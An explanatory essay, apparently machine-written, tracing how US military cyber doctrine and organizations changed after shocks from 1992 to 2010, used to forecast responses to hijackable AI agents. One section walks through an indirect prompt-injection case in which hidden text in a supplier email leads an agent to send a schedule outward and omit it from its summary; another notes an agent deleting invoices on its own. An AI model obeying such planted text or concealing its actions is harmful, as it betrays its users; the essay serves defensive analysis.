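# How Militaries Revised Cyber Doctrine After Attacks, and What That Predicts for Hijackable AI Agents

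## Doctrine, cyber shocks and hijackable AI agents

Military cyber doctrine is the set of official principles by which armed forces plan and conduct operations on computer networks. The United States and other countries have rewritten theirs several times since the 1990s, often after a cyber shock, meaning an exercise, intrusion or attack that made leaders see a weakness in their networks that they had previously tolerated. Armed forces are now adopting AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that take actions through tools, such as reading files, sending messages or running code. These agents bring a newer weakness, because an outsider can sometimes take control of one by hiding instructions in the material it reads. How quickly militaries adapted to earlier shocks is a starting point for estimating how quickly they will adapt to this weakness.

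### What doctrine is

In *National Cyber Doctrine* (2010), Young, then a counsel to the House intelligence committee, calls doctrine the link between strategy and the execution of missions. In the United States, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, publish the doctrine that all the services share. The Joint Chiefs' *Joint Doctrine Home* describes it as official advice and leaves the final judgment to the commander, so it is less binding than an order.

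Joint doctrine is "neither policy nor strategy" according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021), though people often use "doctrine" for anything official about war. Strategy sets aims, and Young's cyber example is defending the American economy. Policy assigns tasks and grants or withholds permission. When Young wrote, US Cyber Command, the American military command for cyberspace, could operate only on the Department of Defense's own networks. Someone with the authority to lift that limit could have done so without a new idea about how to fight. Organization determines who does the work. Defense Secretary Robert Gates made an organizational change on June 23, 2009, when he ordered the creation of Cyber Command. A technical standard specifies how to protect a particular system. One example is SP 800-53, a catalog of security and privacy controls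 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The cyber example of doctrine itself is Joint Publication 3-13, the 2006 edition of the Pentagon's *Information Operations*. It divided computer network operations into attack, defense and exploitation, which meant collecting intelligence through networks. It also grouped them with electronic warfare, psychological operations and deception as ways of affecting an adversary's decisions. Young argued that this grouping held cyber operations back by tying them to influencing human minds. The dispute was about how planners should understand the purpose of a network attack, not about permissions, headcount or firewall settings.

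A binding rule is an instruction, directive or law that a defense organization must follow, while advisory guidance is published advice that no one has to follow. Advisory guidance on AI agents has come quickly. On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on agents with the National Security Agency and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance, published in Australia as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), recommends, among other things, that organizations consider lower-risk alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, but no military unit is required to do so.

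### Why "how long did it take?" has several answers

Young wrote in 2010 that the American military had ordered the creation of a Cyber Command and set up separate cyber organizations in the Army, Navy and Air Force, all without adequate doctrine to guide them. The Pentagon adapted quickly if the endpoint is Gates's order, but slowly if the endpoint is a publication explaining how the new command should fight, so a single figure for how fast it adapted is close to meaningless.

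The useful measure is an adaptation lag, the number of months between a shock and one particular response. Four responses matter:

- The first order is the earliest binding rule that makes units change something because of the shock, for example an instruction to disconnect a certain kind of device.
- The new organization is a command, task force or office whose job is to deal with the exposed weakness. It has two possible dates. Gates ordered Cyber Command in 2009 and it began operating in 2010, so any lag has to state which date it uses.
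- Published doctrine is an approved publication that sets out principles for the new kind of operation. Speeches, concepts and drafts don't count.
- The working force is enough trained people, with the tools and authority they need, to do the job as routine. No signature marks its arrival, which makes it the hardest of the four to date.

Response time starts when leaders learn of the weakness. An intruder may have been inside the network for a year by then, but that year is excluded because detecting intruders is a different skill from changing practices afterwards.

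Doctrine is slow partly by design. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025), joint doctrine rests on capabilities that already exist and on lessons from operations, training and experiments, so practice has to come first. Writing the doctrine then takes a nominal 300 days, not counting an initial assessment. A plan for the revision circulates for 28 days, and a writing team has 90 days to produce a draft. About 120 days of coordination follow, in which the services and commands comment for 60 days and a working group then discusses their objections, voting when necessary. Legal review and signature come after the text is final.

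To save time, the Joint Chiefs of Staff allow a 100-day change for limited updates, an urgent change, and a "joint doctrine note", which temporarily fills a gap but has no authority. Even the 100-day change is slow compared with an order, which needs a decision and a signature. The 2025 manual also allows chapters on emerging practices and future challenges, so doctrine may now discuss some matters before the force has mastered them. The 300 days are a target, though, and we can infer little from them about how long past revisions took.

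### How an attacker hijacks an agent

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government center within NIST, defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools for taking actions at its discretion. This definition is useful here because it shows where the danger arises. The model only produces text, but the scaffolding turns some of that text into actions, so a trick that would make a chatbot write nonsense can make an agent send a file.

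Agent hijacking occurs when an attacker takes control of an agent's actions, usually through instructions hidden in material the agent reads. The main technique is prompt injection, in which a model follows text in its input, or prompt, that it should treat only as data. The Frontier Model Forum separates direct injection, where a user types the malicious text, from indirect injection, where an attacker plants it in a web page, document or email that the agent later retrieves. CAISI uses "agent hijacking" and "indirect prompt injection" as synonyms, but it helps to separate them because hijacking is the result and injection is one route to it. The Frontier Model Forum lists other routes, such as gradually corrupting the memory an agent keeps between tasks or compromising a tool it relies on.

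A logistics officer in an army base's supply office might get a few dozen emails a day from suppliers and want a summary each morning.

1. The office connects an agent to the officer's account. The agent can open the mailbox, search a shared folder of delivery schedules and send mail under the officer's name, because the officer also wants it to confirm dates with suppliers.
2. An outsider emails a quote for winter boots. Under the prices, in white letters on a white background, is a request to send the next boot delivery schedule to an outside address and to leave this out of any summary.
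3. The next morning the agent's software assembles the model's input. It joins the developer's standing instructions, the officer's request for a summary and the text of the new emails. White letters are ordinary text by this point.
4. The model's output contains a summary, and also a call to search the folder and another to send an email. The software carries out both calls, as it would any others.
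5. The file system and the mail server check the officer's credentials, which are valid, and let the actions through. The officer reads a tidy summary with one line about boots.

Nobody stole a password or installed malicious code. A patient reader could use even a dull boot schedule to estimate how many soldiers the base expects by winter.

The damage depended on what the office had connected to the agent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can use. It describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The article recommends a rule borrowed from an online exchange between two developers, that a model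 processing a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. Boot sellers can't open the shared folder, so the agent shouldn't be able to open it while it reads their mail. The hidden request could then only spoil the summary.

The Frontier Model Forum discusses a related rule. An agent becomes far more dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, so designers can withhold one of the three. Each such limit makes the agent less useful. An agent that can't send mail can't confirm a delivery date, for example, so the officer has to write the message. Organizations give agents more access than is safe in large part to avoid losing this usefulness.

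### Why the model has no firm boundary

Hijacking is a recent form of an old problem. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that the problem arises wherever a system fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. In SQL injection, an earlier example, an attacker typed a database command into a website's form field and the database ran it. Engineers fixed this with parameterised queries, which prevent the database engine from interpreting what a visitor typed as a command.

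David C argues that language models have no equivalent. A model's input is one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model works by predicting the next token from the ones before it. The developer's instructions and the boot seller's white letters are both part of that sequence, and nothing in the mechanism marks one as a command and the other as content. Developers can train a model to favor their own instructions, or wrap outside text in labels that identify it as data. Both methods lower the odds of a successful attack but can't rule one out. Filters that search for suspicious phrases are less effective, since an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection was.

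That claim is about models and shouldn't be extended to every system built around one. The Frontier Model Forum describes a design called CaMeL, which converts the user's request into code in a restricted programming language. A separate interpreter, built as conventional software, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces security rules as the code runs, even if the model goes wrong. In the supply office, the interpreter would record that the outside address came from a stranger's email, and a rule could block any message to it. The Frontier Model Forum doubts, however, that fixed rules can always keep an agent both safe and useful, and suggests adding statistical detectors.

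A defense organization can mostly settle a patchable flaw by ordering the patch installed. Hijacking has no complete fix, so the organization also needs standing decisions about which agents may read outside mail, what else they may touch, who approves unusual actions and who watches the logs. These are questions of policy and organization, and eventually of doctrine, so it makes sense to look for precedents in how militaries adapted to network intrusions, though the match is imperfect. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among those who answered CAISI's request that basic cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

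### Hijacking and the threats people confuse with it

An agent can do damage without an attacker. Suppose the officer asks the agent to keep the inbox clear, and it deletes unread invoices. CAISI's 2026 request lists this risk separately from hijacking, as harm from "uncompromised models" that exploit loopholes in their goals or pursue the wrong ones. The two failures can look identical to the officer, because in both the agent did something that nobody in the office wanted. Only a log of what the agent had read beforehand would show whether an outsider was steering it. Tight limits on access help in both cases. Better training and clearer instructions are the main remedy for an agent that misbehaves without an attacker, but they won't stop a determined attacker.

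Attackers can also use agents of their own. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports on documents that show the US Army trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack adversaries. Such an agent does what its owner intends, and its target may not run any agents. CAISI left this kind of misuse out of its request, and the Frontier Model Forum also treats it separately from agent security. One attack can involve both misuse and hijacking, since an adversary's agent could easily write the boot email. That would still be a hijacking, because the weak point is the defender's agent.

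The forecast covers only hijacked agents. The Army's Project Griffin is meant to produce agents that take in data from the service's network sensors and act against intruders automatically. Lawrence (2026), in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*, quotes an Army official as saying, "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed."

After past cyber shocks, how many months did armed forces take to issue a first order, build an organization, publish doctrine and train a working force, and what prompted each response? If those cases are a fair reference class, meaning they are similar enough to the new case for their outcomes to serve as a starting forecast, how soon will defense organizations take the same steps for AI agents that an attacker can turn against their owners?

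## From the first exercises to joint task forces, 1992 to 2007

On December 21, 1992, Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Atwood issued a highly classified directive on "information warfare", apparently the Pentagon's first on the subject. Atwood wanted forces that could gain "a distinct information advantage" over an enemy, in part by corrupting the enemy's systems. The Nextgov column *Pentagon 1992 Memo Detailed Information Warfare Strategy* (2014) concludes that the directive pointed the Pentagon toward attack rather than defense from the start.

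The policy was classified, so few officers could read or use it. Fredericks (1997), the colonel in charge of information operations on the Army staff, wrote in *Information Warfare at the Crossroads* that the classified definition hampered efforts to alert the force to its dependence on computers. Meanwhile, defense analysts made up their own definitions. ALSSA (1995), a center that writes common procedures for the services, studied how each service was developing its doctrine and found that they still had no specific guidance from the department.

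The department replaced Atwood's directive on December 9, 1996. The new one, the Department of Defense's *Information Operations* (1996), made "information operations" the general term for acting against an adversary's information systems while defending one's own, in peacetime as well as war. It limited "information warfare" to operations during a crisis or conflict. The terms changed partly because, as Fredericks explained, civilian agencies had avoided anything with "warfare" in its name. The Pentagon needed their help, since commercial carriers handled more than 95 percent of its telecommunications. Much of the new text was unclassified.

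The directive set policy and left the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to establish the doctrine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine for Information Operations*, the predecessor of the 2006 edition that Young criticized, came out on October 9, 1998. It required commanders of joint forces to set up an information operations cell on their staffs, normally by converting the cell that already planned attacks on enemy command and control. The cell had to start planning at the earliest stage of a campaign and keep jamming, deception, psychological operations, physical destruction and possibly computer network attack from interfering with one another. If one unit wanted to jam a radio network that another was listening to, for example, the cell would have to resolve the conflict. For defense, commanders had to plan four linked activities: protecting systems, detecting attacks, restoring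 what an attack had knocked out and responding to the attacker.

A cell on each commander's staff could look after that commander's operation, but the Pentagon's networks ran through all the commands, and no cell was responsible for the whole. Fredericks reported in 1997 that a draft of the doctrine already existed and was being revised to fit the new directive. The attacks of 1997 and 1998 may have influenced the text, but they did not prompt the drafting.

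### Warnings that reached few commanders

In 1995 the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, ran a tabletop exercise on cyberattacks against the United States. According to Warner's *US Cyber Command's First Decade*, RAND concluded that even a country with a much weaker military could reach American pipelines and power grids through their control networks, so the homeland "may no longer provide a sanctuary from outside attack". A year later the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, warned of a "tunnel of vulnerability". The Pentagon had moved routine business onto networks that it did not control and that millions of anonymous foreigners also used.

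*Information Security*, published on May 22, 1996, by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), estimated that defense computers had been attacked up to 250,000 times in the previous year. That figure is rough because it assumes that the Defense Department detected and reported only about one attack in 150. Better evidence came from test attacks on the department's systems by the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the Pentagon's networks. These attacks succeeded 65 percent of the time. Many security policies were written before computers were networked, and they did not require anyone to report an attack, fix a known hole or assess the damage.

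The Pentagon agreed with every recommendation, but GAO later closed two of the six as not implemented. One of those two would have put a security officer at every installation, with enough time and training to do the job. The department found that its security staff had no career track and were leaving for better-paid private work. GAO's later follow-up, *DOD Information Security*, had "Serious Weaknesses Continue" in its title.

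Some units had already seen the problem. The Air Force's 609th Information Warfare Squadron, in South Carolina, attacked its own side during an exercise in the mid-1990s. Its first commander, Colonel Walter Rhoads, recalled that organizers gave the squadron two hours, and that it used them to take control of the air tasking order, the schedule that assigns aircraft their missions. His account appears in the Atlantic Council's *Lessons From Our Cyber Past* (2012), a transcript of a discussion among early cyber commanders. Results like this impressed the people who saw them, but few senior officers elsewhere took an interest.

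### Eligible Receiver, June 1997

Lieutenant General Kenneth Minihan, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), thought a real attack on the military's networks would be the most dramatic way to get attention. Kaplan (2016), in *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military*, recounts that Minihan spent a year getting permission. Lawyers had to confirm that NSA staff could legally break into military computers, and they imposed one condition, that the attackers use only commercially available equipment and software and none of the agency's secret tools. General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, authorized the scenario on February 16, 1997. Almost nobody outside the attacking team knew it was coming.

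The exercise, Eligible Receiver 97, ran from June 9 to June 13, 1997, according to a later Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing, *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*. Twenty-five NSA officials formed the attacking "Red Team" and played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to pressure Washington into changing its policies. In the first phase, they only simulated attacks on the power grids and emergency phone lines of eight American cities and the island of Oahu. In the second, they broke into real defense computers. Kaplan describes only these two phases, but declassified records examined in Martelle's *Eligible Receiver 97* (2018) point to a third, with staged physical attacks. Role players hijacked a ship at sea, and the scenario included hostages at satellite tracking sites in Guam and Hawaii.

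The break-ins took little skill. Many computers had no password, and others had "password" or "12345". NSA staff searched trash cans for more. The Joint Staff's intelligence directorate held out longest, until a Red Team member phoned the office, claimed to be from the Pentagon's IT department and said that all the passwords needed resetting. The person who answered gave out the existing password.

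On the first day the team got into the National Military Command Center, which would transmit the president's orders in a war. The team's other priority targets included Pacific Command, Space Command, Transportation Command and the agency that manages military supplies. In most places the team left only a marker to prove it had been there, but in some it altered messages, sent false emails, deleted files and tied up phone lines. One officer wrote to his commander, "I don't trust my command-control," and the Red Team intercepted the email. The team also came across real intruders with French internet addresses.

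Accounts differ on how far the team got. Kaplan writes that it penetrated the entire defense network in four days, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff claimed only "many computer systems". The weaker claim is safer because much of the public story comes from people with a stake in it. Martelle notes that the head of the Red Team, its chief targeting officer and the general who briefed the Pentagon on the results all campaigned to declassify the records. Even if the weaker claim is right, a small team with ordinary hacker tools made officers doubt their own communications.

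Repairs started quickly. The Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, a heavily redacted briefing from that summer, lists technical visits to the affected commands between June 23 and July 3. The NSA had already given DISA about 80 percent of its list of weaknesses and expected to finish the rest by August 1. On August 22, 1997, the Joint Chiefs issued a binding instruction that required units to report security incidents, assess risks and correct vulnerabilities. GAO counts this instruction as a response to its 1996 audit. Eligible Receiver may have sped up the instruction, but that is a guess based on the dates.

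Nobody had authority over the response as a whole. Brigadier General John Campbell of the Joint Staff presented the findings to a meeting that included John Hamre, deputy secretary of defense since the end of July. Few officers had noticed the attack, and those who did had no guidelines to follow. Campbell could cite only one person who had reacted effectively, a Marine technical officer in the Pacific who saw a server behaving oddly and took it offline. When Hamre asked who was in charge of fixing the problem, no one in the room knew.

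### Solar Sunrise and Moonlight Maze

A real attack followed from February 1 to 26, 1998, when intruders broke into military systems in an incident the Pentagon code-named Solar Sunrise. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the intruders targeted domain name servers, which translate network names into numerical addresses, and used a well-known flaw in the Solaris operating system. They probed a server for the flaw, used it to get in, planted a program to gather data and came back later to collect the data.

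The attacks alarmed officials because American forces were preparing for possible operations in the Gulf and the attackers had routed some of their traffic through the United Arab Emirates. So far as the briefing shows, the intruders never reached classified war plans, but they obtained many passwords on the unclassified network that the military's transport, pay, medical and logistics systems depended on. Investigators couldn't tell who was responsible, partly because legal restrictions slowed the search. On February 26 the FBI served warrants on two 16-year-old boys in California. On March 18 Israeli police arrested a suspected accomplice who called himself "The Analyzer".

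Solar Sunrise mostly confirmed what the Eligible Receiver exercise had found. A skeptic could attribute the exercise's results to the NSA's skill, but that argument was hard to make about two teenagers with moderately sophisticated tools. In the Atlantic Council discussion, Campbell remembered Solar Sunrise as reinforcing a plan already under way. The Joint Chiefs' briefing contained a more specific lesson, that the department needed a standing response team.

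The same year, network administrators spotted a quieter set of intrusions, later called Moonlight Maze. Investigators came to suspect Russia. According to Warner, FBI official Michael Vatis told Congress in 1999 that intruders had taken large amounts of sensitive but unclassified information from government networks in recent years. Moonlight Maze suggested that a foreign state might be patiently stealing from the Pentagon without breaking anything. It probably strengthened the case for a permanent defensive body, but it can't have been the original reason for it, since Campbell dated the new organization's charter to the summer of 1998.

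The public learned little at the time. Garamone (1999) reported in a March 9 Pentagon news story, *Joint Staff Releases Information Operations Doctrine*, that one major attack was under investigation and that officials would not discuss it. The attack was very likely Moonlight Maze. Secrecy also made it harder to teach from such cases. Jason Healey, who chaired the Atlantic Council discussion, complained in 2012 that instructors still couldn't use an espionage case that was 12 years old.

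### Joint Task Force–Computer Network Defense

The Pentagon answered Hamre's question in December 1998 by setting up Joint Task Force–Computer Network Defense, with Campbell as its first commander. The services' operations deputies had preferred to expand an existing center in San Antonio, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified records. The Joint Chiefs chose a new task force alongside DISA in the Washington area. It became fully operational in June 1999.

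Campbell recalled that the planners were very careful to make the organization "doctrinally correct", so that opponents couldn't attack it on those grounds. They borrowed the ordinary rules of joint command, under which commanders work for commanders. Existing doctrine therefore shaped the organization well before anyone wrote doctrine about it.

The services disliked giving up control of their networks. The Navy objected to a rule that would automatically give the task force authority over a unit's systems once the unit reached a certain "information condition", a network alert level modeled on the DEFCON readiness scale. Rhoads's squadron had tested these levels in February 1996, and Martelle credits Eligible Receiver with speeding up their adoption. The Navy also complained that the first draft of the charter gave both top jobs to Air Force officers.

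Campbell ended up with less power than he wanted. The planners discussed operational control, which would have let the task force broadly organize and direct the services' network defenders, but they had to settle for tactical control, a narrower right to direct particular tasks. Campbell said making it work depended on "the consent of the governed".

The task force started with an authorized staff of 23, plus Campbell, who was also DISA's vice director. Campbell chose people who had credibility with combat units, then sent them for technical training. The staff had grown to about 40 when Major General James Bryan took over in June 2000. Bryan asked to meet his subordinate commanders and found that he had none, so he invited the officers who ran network security in each service. They agreed to accept his directives anyway, an arrangement he called "the great get-along".

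Even so, the task force changed daily practice. Within a few months it had published a common vocabulary for intrusions, so that a "root-level" attempt meant the same thing in Hawaii as in Washington. Bryan credited it with containing Code Red, a fast-spreading malicious program, within a couple of hours on military networks in 2001, though he was judging his own command. Another of GAO's *Information Security* reports, dated March 2001, was more critical. It identified six areas that still needed work, including sharing data from intrusion sensors and regularly checking systems for weaknesses.

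Planners also wanted the task force to practice "active defense", which in its most ambitious form meant pursuing attackers beyond the military's networks. They dropped it from the founding concept after critics objected that nobody had defined it. Later a Pentagon lawyer told Bryan that his authority ended at the edge of the military network. When his staff traced an intruder that far, they handed the case to law enforcement.

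### "Fight the net"

The next change added attack to the task force's mission, and sources disagree on when it happened. U.S. Cyber Command's *Our History* dates the unit's renaming as Joint Task Force–Computer Network Operations to the end of 1999. Warner dates the merger with the military's few network attack planners to 2000, under US Space Command. Bryan, who was in command, gave April 2, 2001, and recalled that General Ralph Eberhart of Space Command had offered him the attack mission the month before. Bryan's date seems the most likely for the handover, because he also recalled that the unit still had its original name when he took command in June 2000. The decision could well have come earlier.

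In October 2002 the Pentagon dissolved Space Command, and the task force moved to US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces. The attack mission was so secret that by about 2003 it took 70 percent of Bryan's time, he said, though it was only 30 percent of the task force's mission. This troubled him because he thought a failed attack would be an embarrassment, while a failed defense could put the country at risk.

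Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved a classified plan, the *Information Operations Roadmap*, on October 30, 2003. Its central idea was that the Defense Department would "fight the net" as it would a weapons system. Rumsfeld wanted networks that would lose performance gradually under attack instead of collapsing. This made commanders running continuous operations responsible for network defense, which had largely been left to technicians. A redacted version of the plan became public about three years later.

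In 2004 Rumsfeld split the task force in two. The director of DISA commanded the defensive part, Joint Task Force–Global Network Operations, and the director of the NSA led the offensive part, Joint Functional Component Command–Network Warfare. Both directors were three-star officers under Strategic Command, and Warner explains that this arrangement let each part grow while keeping both under one senior commander. Defense Secretary Robert Gates later reunited the two parts in Cyber Command.

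Also in 2004, the Joint Chiefs' National Military Strategy named cyberspace a "domain" of military operations alongside air, land, sea and space. It set the aim of keeping access to cyberspace but did not explain how to fight there. Rhoads said Air Force staff had talked about cyberspace as a domain in the 1990s. At the Atlantic Council event in 2012, Healey still said the Pentagon had only recently begun to treat it as one.

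The doctrine changed less than the strategy. When the Joint Chiefs revised Joint Publication 3-13 in February 2006, they dropped the term "information warfare", brought the text into line with Rumsfeld's roadmap, and made computer network operations one of five core capabilities. Two years after the strategy had put cyberspace on the same level as the sea, the doctrine still kept the grouping the department had settled on in 1996.

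Titan Rain was the American name for a series of intrusions, beginning about 2003, into the networks of military installations and defense contractors. Investigators traced them to computers in China. The campaign had little visible effect on published doctrine, though classified orders may have followed it. In their summary of the 2006 changes, the Joint Chiefs of Staff named the 2003 roadmap as the source of the revision. Warner's account goes from the 2004 split to the decision to create Cyber Command without mentioning Titan Rain, and U.S. Cyber Command's own chronology also omits it.

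The likely reason is that the Titan Rain intruders, like those in Moonlight Maze, copied files and left the systems running. Generals therefore saw none of the dead phone lines or forged emails that officers had found during Eligible Receiver. One speaker at the 2012 event thought that the United States had "kind of ceded that battleground" to foreign states that stole information this way.

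## The 2008 malware infection and the creation of Cyber Command

In October 2008, NSA analysts discovered the next important intrusion, a malicious program called agent.btz on the military's classified networks. It searched for documents to steal and, like the Titan Rain intruders, caused no obvious damage. This time the Pentagon reacted within weeks, and within eight months Gates had ordered the creation of Cyber Command.

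Agent.btz probably stood out from earlier thefts because it turned up on classified networks. The earlier thefts had involved unclassified files on networks with known holes. William Lynn, who became deputy secretary of defense in 2009, recalled at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Foreign Affairs Live* series that until then "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated". Agent.btz disproved an assumption that people relied on, so it counts as a cyber shock even though it did little visible damage.

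### How the program got in and spread

*Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) is the fullest public account, based on interviews with two dozen current and former officials and others who knew the operation. The malware had circulated on the internet for months. In June 2008 it appeared on the military computers of a NATO government, and Mikko Hypponen of the Finnish security firm F-Secure gave it the next name in the company's sequence. Four months later the NSA found it on the network that carries secret material for the Pentagon and State Department. It had also infected the separate top-secret network.

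Both networks were "air-gapped", meaning physically separate from the public internet. Agent.btz crossed the gap on USB drives:

1. Someone plugs a drive into an infected computer, perhaps in an internet café, and the program copies itself onto the drive.
2. The same person plugs the drive into a classified machine. A Windows feature called autorun starts programs on a drive as soon as the computer detects it, so nobody has to open a file.
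3. The program copies itself onto every other drive that people use on that machine, and those drives carry it to more computers.
4. On each computer it looks for documents and sends out signals, called beacons, asking a master computer what to take and how to send it.

Agent.btz's beacons revealed its presence, but most never left the network because the air gap still blocked outbound traffic. Officials found no evidence that the program ever reached its master computer or delivered any secret documents.

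Lynn (2010) wrote in *Defending a New Domain*, a *Foreign Affairs* article, that the infection began when someone inserted a flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive. Nakashima's sources were less certain. They thought an internet café in Afghanistan was a likely starting point, but investigators collected thousands of drives without identifying the first one. Many officials suspected Russia's spy service, and Russia denied it. Others thought Russian criminals might have written the program.

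Some of the troops who cleaned up the infection doubted that spies were behind it. Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, pointed out that agent.btz was a variant of a worm that the security firm Symantec had rated "Risk Level 1: Very Low". Lynn agreed that it wasn't the most capable threat, but argued that a compromise by something so modest showed that the Pentagon needed a new approach. He was right that the case for better defenses didn't depend on who wrote the code.

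### Operation Buckshot Yankee

The timeline for this case starts on the afternoon of Friday, October 24, 2008, when Richard Schaeffer, the NSA's top official for protecting computer systems, told the agency's director, General Keith Alexander, about the breach. By evening the NSA had briefed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the deputy secretary of defense and senior members of Congress.

The analysts had an idea for a fix by the next morning. Agent.btz was sending requests for instructions, so they would reply with a command to shut down. They loaded a server into a truck, drove it to a nearby DISA office and ran a test at 2:30 p.m., less than a day after Schaeffer walked into Alexander's office. The copy of the malware on the server went dormant.

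Cleaning the real networks took far longer. Technicians had to take each infected computer offline, clean it and reformat its hard drive. The defensive task force, Joint Task Force–Global Network Operations, did most of this work. Meanwhile, the NSA's foreign hacking unit looked for new variants outside the military's networks so that defenders could prepare for them. The task force's offensive counterpart proposed ways to neutralize agent.btz on non-military computers, including some in other countries. Senior officials rejected the proposals because they judged the malware to be espionage, not an attack.

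The defenders also lacked basic information about their own network. General Kevin Chilton, the head of Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on it and how they were configured. He later said he couldn't get an answer in over a month. Nakashima reported that new infections tapered off in early 2009. Shachtman reported that the stop-and-go cleanup took nearly 14 months, which would mean it ended around December 2009.

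### The ban on removable drives

Strategic Command raised the military's network alert level and then, in November 2008, banned memory sticks, thumb drives, camera cards and some other removable media on Defense Department computers. In its message, which Washington Technology's *To USB or not to USB* (2010) quotes, the command blamed "our poor personal practices" for giving the adversary a way in. The ban was the first binding rule issued in response to the infection, and it came within about a month.

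Nakashima calls the ban the most controversial order of the operation. Many officers in Iraq and Afghanistan objected because they used the drives to download combat imagery and share reports after a mission. The supply office has a similar difficulty with its email agent, because the risky connection is also the useful one. Route Fifty's *DOD lifts ban on USB drives* (2010) describes the rule as unpopular and potentially unenforceable.

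Strategic Command eased the ban on February 12, 2010, after 15 months. Garamone (2010) reported in *Military officials ease thumb drive, flash media bans* that the new conditions were strict. Troops could use only drives that the government had bought and inventoried, and only for essential missions. Each command or service had to name someone to approve their use, and auditors would check random users and drives. Strategic Command also put together kits of scanning hardware and software, which went first to units in Afghanistan.

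Vice Admiral Carl Mauney, the command's deputy commander, said the department had developed safe ways to use the drives. Washington Technology, citing a report in *Wired*, said the reason was that the command lacked the support to enforce a ban indefinitely. Both explanations could be true, since people evading the ban in the field would have been a good reason to speed up work on the kits.

Each service then decided separately when to lift the ban. The Air Force would keep its ban until it had written its own procedures, according to Hoggatt (2010), *Thumb drives/flash media still prohibited on Air Force network*. The Army also waited, and the U.S. Army's *Ban on USB devices in Army remains for now* listed properly configured networks among the conditions for lifting the ban. For many users, the ban lasted longer than 15 months. The military could issue the emergency order quickly because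 it was crude, but a rule that let people keep working needed equipment, approvals and audits, which took more than a year to arrange.

The infection also led to changes that outlasted the ban. The Pentagon sped up installation of a system for detecting threats on individual computers, and made security training and software patches mandatory. Chilton said commanders had previously regarded cyberspace as the system administrator's responsibility.

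### Gates's order and a late start

Gates signed the order for the new command on June 23, 2009. The Department of Defense's *Establishment of a Subordinate Unified U.S. Cyber Command* (2009) required Strategic Command to dissolve its two cyber task forces and combine their work under one officer. Gates intended the NSA director to fill this role and receive a fourth star. He wanted an implementation plan by September 1, initial operating capability by October 2009 and full capability by October 2010.

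Cyber Command began operations on May 21, 2010, seven months late. In U.S. Strategic Command's *Full Operational Capability (FOC) of US Cyber Command* (2010), a memo to Gates, Chilton blamed the delay on the process of confirming Alexander as its commander. The confirmation therefore accounted for much of the time between the infection and the start of the new command.

Chilton wrote that memo on September 21, 2010, to advise against declaring full capability on October 1. He thought the headquarters staff was ready, but that the command had too few cyber forces to conduct offensive operations or support other commanders' war plans. Alexander also did not have legal authority for everything the command was supposed to do. Chilton called approving an operation named Gladiator Phoenix the necessary first step toward fixing that.

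The command went to full operations on October 31 anyway, the last day Gates's order allowed. The Pentagon didn't sign the Gladiator Phoenix order until February 2011, after the Justice Department, the State Department, the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security had all objected. Even then, the rules confined the military to defending its own networks unless the president gave special permission. The label "full capability" showed only that the headquarters had met its deadline, and it is poor evidence of what the command could do.

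### Did the infection cause the command?

Lynn made the best-known case that the infection led to Cyber Command. In his 2010 article he called the infection a wake-up call and the response to it a turning point in American cyberdefense. Alexander later told Nakashima that the infection had been "a great catalyst". The timing fits. Rumsfeld's split of the task forces had lasted more than four years when the infection occurred, and Gates ordered them merged eight months later.

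But the idea of a large cyber headquarters was older. *From Conception to Birth* (Moore, 2014), a thesis on the Air Force's cyber organization, traces the service's plans to 2005, when it added cyberspace to its mission statement. On November 1, 2006, its chief of staff directed a general to prepare for a new major command. Some people outside the Air Force saw this as an attempt to take over the cyber mission. The plan collapsed after the service's two top leaders had to resign, and their successors settled for a smaller organization. The planned headquarters would have belonged to one service, so it was at most a rival to the joint command that Gates created.

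Shachtman's evidence is more direct. He reported that Pentagon leaders were already considering a consolidation before November 2008 and that Buckshot Yankee "turbo-charged" it. Warner goes further and explains Gates's decision without mentioning the infection. He writes that modest operational successes by the two task forces helped convince Gates in 2008 that they could and should work under a single commander.

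Warner's account gives only the year. The defensive task force did most of the Buckshot Yankee cleanup, so the successes that impressed Gates might include the first weeks of that work. If Gates made up his mind before October, the infection can't have given him the idea. If he did so in November or December, Warner and Lynn may be describing the same events, with Warner treating them as a success for the defenders and Lynn as a failure of the defenses.

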